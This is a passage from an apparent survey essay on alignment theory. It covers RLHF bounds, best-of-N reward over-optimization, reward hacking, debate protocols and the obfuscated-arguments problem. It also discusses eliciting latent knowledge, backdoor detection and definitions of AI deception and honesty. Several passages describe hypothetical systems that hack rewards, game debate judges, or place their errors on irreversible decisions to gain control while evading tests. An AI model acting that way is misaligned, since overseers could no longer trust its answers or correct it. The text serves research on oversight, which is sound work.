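They fixed this with pessimism like that of Cohen and Hutter's learner, but applied it to the reward functions that fit the data instead of to possible worlds. After one comparison, C's reward could still be very low, so the program stays with A. If the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give, the shortfall is of order √(d/n), and no method can improve on that rate.

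The rate leaves out a large constant. When one answer is much better than another, staff nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. The resulting constant multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 26 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and by about 22,600 if they lie between −5 and 5.

Zhu and colleagues also considered staff who rank several answers at once. OpenAI had split each ranking into pairs to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues showed that fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller variance as n goes to infinity. Their paper began with the alignment problem, and its results included a rate, a matching lower bound and an asymptotic comparison. But its theorem about the failure of the ordinary method is also relevant to safety, and gave developers a reason for the penalty in step 3.

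Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that for a wide range of preference models, existing algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from preferences with little or no added difficulty. Their results also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, the goal is a policy that is preferred at least half the time over any other policy. This goal doesn't assume a single reward function, but it still defines success by what people prefer.

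*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) tries to explain why RLHF needs so little human feedback. It sorts earlier theory by whether the learner collects its data as it goes and by how complicated the learner's model of the environment may be. These are standard divisions in reinforcement learning theory, and neither concerns whether the feedback is right.

### The best of 500 answers

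A program can also use a reward model without step 3. In best-of-N sampling, it draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 percent of answers are fluent, reassuring and dangerous. Their true value is 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. It scores all other answers correctly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The program returns an overrated answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The average true value of the answer it returns is 0.99^N · N/(N + 1).

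| Answers drawn | Chance of returning an overrated one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

A little selection for high scores helps a lot, but more selection undoes the gain. The average score keeps rising towards 1, so anyone watching only the scores would think the results were steadily improving. The reward model is good by the usual measure, with a mean squared error of 0.01. The lethal triage rule failed no more often in use than its average error implied, but here selecting for high scores raises the failure rate from 1 percent to 99 percent.

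Leo Gao and colleagues had already reported such over-optimization in experiments when Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed it. They let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base model. Their bound on regret, in true reward and against a chosen comparison policy, is of order

C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. They also proved that this growth is real, since in some problems the regret of best-of-N is at least of order √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithms. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee a small regret.

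C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its answers than the base model does. A policy that picks evenly from the best twentieth of the base model's answers has a C of 20. Huang and colleagues showed that every algorithm has a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²) on some problem. With C = 20 and ε² = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.11, regardless of how much computing the algorithm uses.

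Best-of-N can't always match this limit. Even with the ideal N, its regret can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For a typical error ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, leaving out other factors. (It does reach the better rate when no single answer is much more common under the comparison policy than in the base model.)

Their alternative limits how far a high score can raise an answer's probability. The program draws N answers, computes a cut-off λ from their scores, and gives each answer a weight of

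max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β controls the caution and λ makes the average weight 1. It then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, β = 0.022 gives a cut-off of about 0.8, and no answer becomes more than about nine times as likely as it was in the base model. The program returns an overrated answer about 9 percent of the time, and the average true value is 0.85. Both figures stay nearly the same however large N gets. Experiments on school mathematics problems showed the expected pattern, with the accuracy of best-of-N first rising and then falling while the new method held steady.

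This weighting amounts to a penalty based on the χ² divergence. Developers more often use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. Audrey Huang and others showed in 2024 that a Kullback–Leibler penalty can miss the optimal guarantee whatever its strength. Gao's experiments led to a similar conclusion. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of language model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues, reports that the penalty in those experiments acted merely like stopping the optimization early.

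Giving dangerous answers 9 percent of the time would still be unacceptable in a hospital. The guarantee concerns average reward, and in this example the cautious method earns a higher average than best-of-10 but gives almost the same share of dangerous answers. Still, the theory addresses a failure that developers had seen in practice, and it led to a method that reduces that failure.

### When the reward leaves something out

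*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a reward that omits something people care about, rather than one that is wrong about a few answers, as in the best-of-N example. In the paper's model, the state of the world has L desirable attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A person's utility depends on all L, but the robot maximizes a proxy that depends on fewer.

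Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the robot maximizes only revenue and engagement, it raises each to 7.07 and drives the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is 0, the total falls to 14.1.

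If the optimization converges, the neglected attributes always end up at their minimum, because otherwise the robot could take a little more from them and improve its proxy. The main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided a neglected attribute can fall far enough. The condition is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall for ever without either exceeding the resource limit or making utility very low.

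In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reply, Neth objects that this condition is too weak to imply that people end up worse off, because the minimum may not be low enough. In one example, a world that starts with a utility of 4 ends with 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that the theorems describe only the long run. They include no rate, so a website can't use them to work out how much optimization is safe.

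The NeurIPS reviewers raised a related worry in their summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings but praised the paper for formalizing an important issue in a novel way. At least in this case, a leading conference rewarded a new definition of an alignment problem.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a given room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy reward adds at least one counted room, which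 makes up for the kitchen if the robot stops cleaning it.

The result changes once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any finite environment where all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and apart from these exceptions, two such sums always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

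The definition counts any disagreement, however small, and however unlikely the robot is to find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. A useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular reward model is dangerous. Huang and colleagues' bound is closer to describing that.

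### When people prefer the wrong answer

These papers show that theorists could prove results about a wrong reward. But Zhu and colleagues' rate holds only if people's choices reveal the right one. Suppose staff compare answers to patients' difficult questions and choose a reassuring answer over an accurate one 73 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model will learn to score the reassuring answer about 1 point higher. A program that always reassures then has no regret according to the theory, even when an accurate answer was available.

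Huang and colleagues formally avoid this assumption by letting the true reward differ from the reward model in any way. But someone still has to know ε. If staff can't recognize a dangerous answer, comparing the reward model with their judgments won't reveal the error, and more comparisons won't reduce it if they all come from people with the same blind spot.

The theorems would have to drop several assumptions to apply to systems that people cannot evaluate. Human mistakes might not be random, since people may systematically favour answers whose flaws are hard to see. Nobody could measure the reward model's error against the truth. The comparisons might not cover the answers that matter, because a more capable system could give kinds of answers that nobody had judged. The system might also learn which answers persuade its judges, so that their errors would depend on its behaviour.

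Without the assumption about human mistakes, the problem is impossible to solve unless the program has other information. For example, staff who can't tell two treatment plans apart will choose each half the time, whether plan A is better by 1 or plan B is. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so any program loses at least 0.5 on average in one of them, however many comparisons it has. This is Le Cam's two-point argument applied to a problem where more data doesn't help distinguish the two cases, so the loss doesn't converge to zero at any rate.

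Theorists have made some progress on learning from judges who are weaker than the learner. Gan and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in which strong models, trained on labels from weaker models, outperformed their teachers. Several later theorems bound the improvement:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.5 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.2, the student's error is at most 0.3. These theorems require a convex class of predictors, meaning that a weighted average of any two predictors in the class also belongs to it. The errors are again averages over one distribution. The student improves only because it can't fit all of the teacher's mistakes. A very capable student may well be able to reproduce them exactly, in which case the disagreement would be zero and no improvement would be guaranteed. Other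 proposals give the judge more information, for example by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

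## Stating alignment problems as theorems

Most theorems about human feedback assume that people can recognize a good answer. Some researchers have tried to prove results about systems whose answers nobody can check directly. A useful theorem of this kind needs a formal object for the AI system, another for what people want from it, assumptions that somebody can check, and a conclusion that matters. The PAC guarantee has all four: a predictor, a loss, independent draws from one distribution, and a limit on the error rate. In alignment, what people want is much harder to write down than a loss is in PAC learning.

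### Debate as an interactive proof

Complexity theorists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak "verifier" checks the claims of a powerful "prover" that it doesn't trust. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied the idea to alignment. In its proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

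Suppose one system, Alice, claims to have added up 2^20 hospital bills, about a million, and another, Bob, disputes the total. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the bills. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single bill, which a person can read.

Irving and colleagues got a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. With optimal play, debate can then answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Optimal play is a strong assumption because it may require exponential time. The researchers called the complexity results "analogies only". In practice, debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treated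 as an empirical question.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the assumption more realistic. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without anyone specifying how. They then treat what people want as whatever a long and careful series of human judgments would conclude. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of that series, Bob points to one mistake, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

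Real judges are inconsistent, so another version lets the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. It requires that a small change in those probabilities change the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of judgments then grows as K² but still does not grow with length. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof has different constants. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the judge's queries to the transcript, and proves that a judge needs at least on the order of log n queries when the answer depends on all n inputs.

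### A protocol for arguments with hidden flaws

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. But if Alice only has to expand the parts that Bob challenges, she can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

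Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
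3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities settles what they imply about the original claim.
4. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with more points at stake each time.
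6. At the last level a person judges a small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgment.

For example, Alice claims that a ten-part treatment plan is safe because each part is safe. A person can judge any single part. Suppose one part is dangerous but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the plan is certainly unsafe and that each part has a 90 percent chance of being safe. These figures are consistent if exactly one part is dangerous, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Whichever part she picks, the person will find it safe nine times in ten, as Bob predicted, so her expected score is zero.

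Now suppose all ten parts are safe, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same probabilities anyway. Alice picks any part, says that 90 percent is too low, and gains 0.1 points when the person finds it safe. If Bob had admitted that the plan was safe, Alice would have received only the initial reward of 0.01. Since Bob loses whatever Alice gains, he does better by being honest.

The size of these rewards depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the ten-part plan, ρ is 10, because 10 percent doubt about each part can add up to certainty that the plan is unsafe. For a majority vote of three reviewers, ρ is only 2.

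The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob against whom

Alice's average score ≤ P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Alice can therefore get close to the highest score only by being right nearly always. A second theorem concerns equilibria in which Bob responds to Alice's strategy and Alice allows for that. There, she answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that the assumptions fail on a much smaller share.

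The bound on Bob's effort is large, although the paper describes his effort as comparable to Alice's. With three subclaims at each level, ρ = 2, five levels and a guarantee of 95 percent, Bob may need about 1.6 trillion steps for each bit of the question, ignoring constants, and he may consult a copy of Alice at every step. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

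Some of the assumptions do less harm than others when they fail. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim but still doesn't reward false ones. If people make systematic mistakes, however, the protocol rewards answers that agree with those mistakes. Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports some benefits from debate but argues that, with current models and protocols, training produces debaters that game the judge unless developers restrict them.

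### Errors that a system can place

Even a successful theorem of this kind leaves a gap, described in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Guarantees based on learning theory usually allow a share ε of failures and treat them as randomly distributed over the data, but a sufficiently advanced system might be able to choose where it fails.

Suppose a program is guaranteed to be wrong at most once in 1,000 questions, and a hospital network asks it a million questions a year. Ten of these concern irreversible decisions, such as whether the program may order drugs without a doctor's approval. If the errors fall at random, the chance that the program gets any of the ten wrong is at most about 1 percent. But a program seeking more control could get all ten wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would be one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the guarantee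 allows.

Testing on a collection of dangerous cases would expose the lethal triage rule, but it is less useful here if the program can distinguish tests from real decisions. Reducing ε doesn't help much either, because the hospital would need an error rate below one in a million to rule out a single bad answer a year.

One response is to limit what any single answer can do. AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on just one, which resembles the restriction to low-stakes uses in the debate safety case. Another response is to assume that an adversary chooses where the errors occur, as Kearns and Li did with corrupted training data. AISI proposes this for human judges. The theorist would assume that people are wrong about some unknown share of the questions, then design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever some possible set of those errors could reverse the answer.

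In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) got a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of problems. They objected that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and they wanted to check a single untrusted system. No efficient method can do this for every computation that uses an oracle, because the result may depend on every one of a huge number of oracle judgments, and a verifier would have to check them all. They therefore assumed the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the judgments change.

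Suppose a system must misreport more than 5 percent of the judgments to report a false result. Checking 59 of them at random then has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one false report. The calculation is the same as for a held-out test, but it works against an adversary because the system must commit to its reports before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Most of the technical work goes into enforcing that order.

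In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) save the system's state and restore it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In their experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits replaced human judgment. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments to check computations that used up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

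These guarantees apply to each question rather than to an average over questions. If the hospital runs the protocol on all ten irreversible decisions, the guarantees still apply even if the program's errors are concentrated in those decisions. They hold only if each decision rests on many judgments, no small group of those judgments can reverse it, and the judgments are right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who carries out a check incorrectly, but whoever uses the theorem must supply a limit on how often that happens. It isn't clear where such a limit would come from for a task that no person understands well.

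### What impossibility theorems rule out

Other researchers have tried to prove that some form of alignment is impossible. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, model a language model as an online learner that decides, token by token, whether each candidate belongs in a safe response. A list of safe responses represents what people want. The smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the list. This is the depth of the largest branching sequence of yes-or-no questions in which every pattern of answers fits some response on the list.

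In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers may be unable to predict how many mistakes a model will make. They see some benefit in this, because attackers without the safe responses can't predict it either.

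The conclusion about real systems is much weaker than the title suggests. Only a precise limit on mistakes is hard to compute. A rough one is easy, because a learner that starts with a million hypotheses and follows the majority of those that remain makes at most 20 mistakes. A developer who wants to know how often a model fails would test it rather than calculate a worst-case dimension. An attacker needs one prompt that works, not an estimate of the total number of mistakes, and the paper itself describes automated attacks that find such prompts.

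Even the hardness result may not last, because it relies on a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Guan and colleagues mention recent results, discovered by AI and still under review, that would refute that hypothesis if correct. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof would then no longer show that the problem is hard, though it might still be hard for other reasons.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects more general results showing that verifying even simple properties of a neural network can be intractable and that no algorithm can verify every program of a sufficiently general kind.

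A worst-case impossibility means that no single method works for every system. Großmann accepts that some systems may still not be hard to check. Developers may be able to build such a system. Because of the impossibility for general oracle computations, Chen and colleagues studied robust oracle computations, much as PAC learning restricts the hypothesis class.

But the worst case matters more when something selects for it. A random argument is unlikely to have a flaw that can be found only by solving a factoring problem. A debater rewarded for winning might learn to produce such arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose without prompting in earlier experiments. So a safety researcher can't dismiss a hard case just because it is rare among randomly chosen systems or arguments.

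### Programmes that look for definitions first

Some researchers think theorists don't yet have the right objects to prove theorems about. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy set out a learning-theoretic agenda that aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, from which a definition of alignment could follow. One obstacle is that most guarantees, including her own for learners that ask for help, require the learner's hypotheses to include the real world, and no program could hold a complete description of a world that contains it.

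Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of possible worlds rather than a single one. A hypothesis might describe how a hospital's weekday admissions behave and leave weekends unspecified. The learner chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across the set is best, much as in Wald's game against Nature. This approach has led to regret bounds, first for bandits and then for more general decision problems. These theorems need a weaker assumption than earlier ones, but they still take the reward as given, so they don't yet describe what people want.

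The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began from a more concrete problem, eliciting latent knowledge. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the AI may know that the diamond is gone though the picture looks normal. Developers want to train a reporter that reveals what the AI knows, but training could instead produce one that says whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. The two reporters give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, so more data of that kind can't favour the honest one. ARC proposed many training methods and looked for counterexamples to each, but found no method that survived.

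ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate how a network behaves without proving it and can change in light of new considerations. These arguments treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. One example involves a random reversible circuit that turns 30-bit strings into 30-bit strings. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that does too, so there should be about 1,000 such cases. A circuit with none would be very unlikely to arise by chance. ARC conjectures that every circuit with none has a short explanation that a computer can check, while nearly all random circuits have no explanation that passes the check. If a network's safe behaviour also had an explanation, one could flag inputs on which the network behaved normally for a different reason. AISI lists the conjecture among the open problems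 it would like theorists to solve.

A 2024 paper from ARC on backdoors comes closer to the problem of deliberately placed errors. An attacker changes a function on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else, and a defender must recognize the trigger when it appears. With unlimited computing power, the VC dimension essentially determines whether the defender can succeed. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits. The positive results assume a random trigger, so they don't cover a system that fails on the inputs where failing benefits it most.

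ARC's experiments have so far involved small models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the chance of outputs as rare as one in a billion in small language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling but worse than a targeted search for inputs that produce the rare output. Since 2025 ARC has pursued a more easily measured target, estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling could with the same computing time.

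*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson objected, also in 2024, that such a proof applies to the model, not the world, and that nobody has a sufficiently precise model of something like the human body. Großmann gives a case where even a good model would fail. An AI helps a company optimize a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction emerges later. The approach looks more promising for machines in controlled settings, where engineers already have accurate models.

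Sorting the attempts by what they contain shows where the gaps are:

| Attempt | What people want | Assumption that is hard to check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | The answer that human judgments support | Training reaches an equilibrium | Right on most questions |
| Proofs for robust computations | The same | No few judgments decide the result | A false result is probably caught |
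| Spelda and Stritecky | A list of safe responses | A conjecture in complexity theory | A mistake bound is hard to compute |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A given reward | Some hypothesis partly describes the world | Low regret |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | An honest report | Not yet settled | None yet |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A written specification | The model of the world is accurate | The specification holds in the model |

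The attempts with the firmest theorems ask for correct answers or high reward. The one that asks for honesty has no positive theorem.

### Whether formalizing helps

Defenders of formal work argue that writing a definition down exposes confusion. For example, an earlier version of the prover-estimator debate paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who became co-authors found the error and corrected the definition. An informal claim about what makes an argument fragile could have stayed wrong for years. But experiments can expose mistakes too. According to AISI, they revealed the obfuscated arguments problem.

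The opposing view is that words like intent, harm and deception lose their meaning when turned into mathematics. Großmann points out that an intention may be an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or something the user would have endorsed later. Unless people specify which one they mean, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. He concludes that no single stable target exists, but he also wants people to judge a system against a target fixed in advance, which requires some definition.

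Honesty is a fair test, since AISI chose it as an initial focus partly because it seemed relatively easy to define precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes to be true. Suppose a program tells a patient that a scan is clear. If it believes this but is wrong, it is honest but not truthful. If it believes the scan shows a tumour but the scan is in fact clear, it is truthful but not honest.

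AISI writes that debate currently rewards correctness, and that honesty is intuitively necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Formalizing the terms did reveal a confusion here. Under the 2026 definitions, honesty isn't strictly necessary either, because a system can give a correct answer that it doesn't believe. Developers therefore can't simply reward true answers and expect honest systems.

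Belief is difficult to measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about a fact in a neutral setting, treats a consistent answer as the model's belief, and checks whether the model says something different under pressure. This catches a model that changes its answer to please a user, but it would miss one that had learned to tell the same lie in both settings.

Definitions of deception run into a similar problem. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) quotes one by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in which a deceiver intentionally causes someone's decision, and that person believes something false that the deceiver does not believe. To apply this to algorithms, the paper replaces belief with acting as though something were true, and drops intention. Under the revised definition, a hospital program would count as deceptive if an ordinary bug made it display an outdated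 waiting time of 20 minutes while its scheduler used 40, because patients would accept a false statement that the program doesn't act on.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a purely behavioural definition of deception can be useful for classifying risks, since patients are misled whatever the mechanism, but is too coarse to show whether deception explains what a model did. A theorem about systems that strategically place their errors would need a finer definition.

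So the critics are right about the definitions that people can currently measure, but not about formal definitions in general. The formal definition kept the distinction between truth and belief, and lost content only when observable behaviour replaced belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a similar position, treating dishonesty as "operationally undefined" unless researchers can determine what a model assesses as true. Fairness theorists could start from court records of who reoffended. A theory of honesty would need comparable records of what models believe, and for now interpretability can supply them only in some cases.

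## Funded attempts to redirect theory, with their costs and gains

Since 2025, governments, companies and philanthropists have offered theorists substantial money to work on alignment. Many applied, which suggests that they were interested in such questions and had ideas about them. It is too early to judge the resulting theorems.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million from an international group of backers, on 30 July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before.

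UK AISI gave applicants to its alignment research fund six weeks to apply. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and announced 60 grants in February 2026, so about one application in 13 succeeded. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

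Several of the projects are close to learning theory or statistics. The first two below come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and the third from Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*:

| Researchers | Aim |
|---|---|
| Ben Van Roy | A general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Finding out what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
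| Linglong Kong | Statistical foundations for correcting resistant bad behaviour with few examples |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution |

The fund reached at least one theorist from the classical tradition, Duchi, who helped derive AdaGrad from a regret bound in 2010. It was also open to other fields, and gave grants to economists and to a group at the ELLIS Institute (2026) that studies whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The 800 applications therefore show wide interest in alignment funding, but the share that came from theorists is unknown.

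UK AISI had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, it was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. Several members of the team behind the fund had left to start a new organization, Resolution. Their departure may be connected to the change of plan, but AISI gave no reason for the change.

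### What AISI asks learning theorists

AISI's learning-theory agenda lists 32 established problems and another 27 on which AISI knew of no earlier work. Many look familiar:

| Question | Nearest classical subject | Earlier work known to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| How many examples does it take to learn a reward that depends on things nobody observes directly? | Sample complexity | Some |
| How fast can further training erode a model's safety constraints? | Rates | None |
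| How likely is it that some attack still gets past a model that checks its own output? | PAC-Bayes and compression bounds | None |
| How many malicious examples in a prompt force a given error rate? | Malicious noise | None |
| Can an oversight method decline unsafe questions and keep regret bounded? | KWIK learning and regret | None |
| How much harm can a system's mistakes cause, given the adversary's power? | None very close | None |

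The last question departs furthest from classical theory, which takes the severity of each error as given by the loss function and then averages it. AISI wants a bound that relates an adversary's influence to the severity of the failure, which could range from a typo in a discharge note to a recommended dose a hundred times the right amount.

The first question also changes more than its wording suggests, because people care about things like suffering, which a program can only infer. Let R*(S) be the true value of a hidden state S. AISI asks when the data could determine R*, how many examples that would take, and what to do if the data can't determine it. If they can't, AISI suggests finding lower and upper limits for R* that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. Suppose the value of treatment plan A lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and that of plan B between −100 and 0.9.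 A program that knows only these limits can still avoid B. If every plan's lower limit were −100, the limits would be correct but wouldn't help the program rule out a catastrophic plan.

Another question on the new list is whether a learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than the horizon even when the environment contains traps and lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. Plaut and colleagues handled traps with a mentor whose policy belonged to a known class, and infra-Bayesian learners handle some wrong hypotheses, but AISI wants both at once. It proposes password-guessing games as a test. Suppose a medicine cabinet has a 20-bit code and locks permanently after three wrong guesses. Any learner that doesn't know the code has about a three in a million chance of opening it, so its regret is close to the maximum when compared with someone who does. A theorist therefore has to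 choose a fairer comparison before proving anything, and how meaningful the theorem is will depend largely on that choice.

The agenda formulates safety questions for theorists, which makes it easier to turn them into questions about rates, as earlier theorists did with malicious noise. The old risk remains that theorists will answer only the parts that resemble questions about rates.

### Singular learning theory

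Some of AISI's questions draw on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s using algebraic geometry. Classical asymptotic statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different distribution and that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks violate both assumptions because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

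Watanabe's theory measures how much room there is around a good setting. Take a model with one weight, w, whose best value is 0. If its excess loss is w², the weights with an excess loss below 0.0001 form an interval 0.02 wide. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide. In general the volume of weights within ε of the best loss shrinks roughly like

ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient, equal to 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A smaller λ means that the model is effectively simpler. For a classical model with d parameters λ is d/2, but for a neural network it can be far smaller.

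The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weights and updates on n examples. Such a learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·ln n,

leaving out smaller terms, where L is the region's average loss on the data. Suppose the lethal triage rule has a λ that is lower by 2 than the correct rule's. The rare condition affects one patient in 10,000, and each such error adds 5 to the total loss, so the lethal rule's average loss is higher by 0.0005. The learner prefers the lethal rule until 0.0005·n exceeds 2·ln n, at about 43,000 cases. With 20,000 cases it will typically have seen two patients with the condition and still prefer the rule that sends them away.

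This formula predicts which rule the learner will end up with and when it will switch, whereas a PAC theorem allows either rule. If a similar calculation worked for large networks, developers could anticipate a dangerous simplification before deployment.

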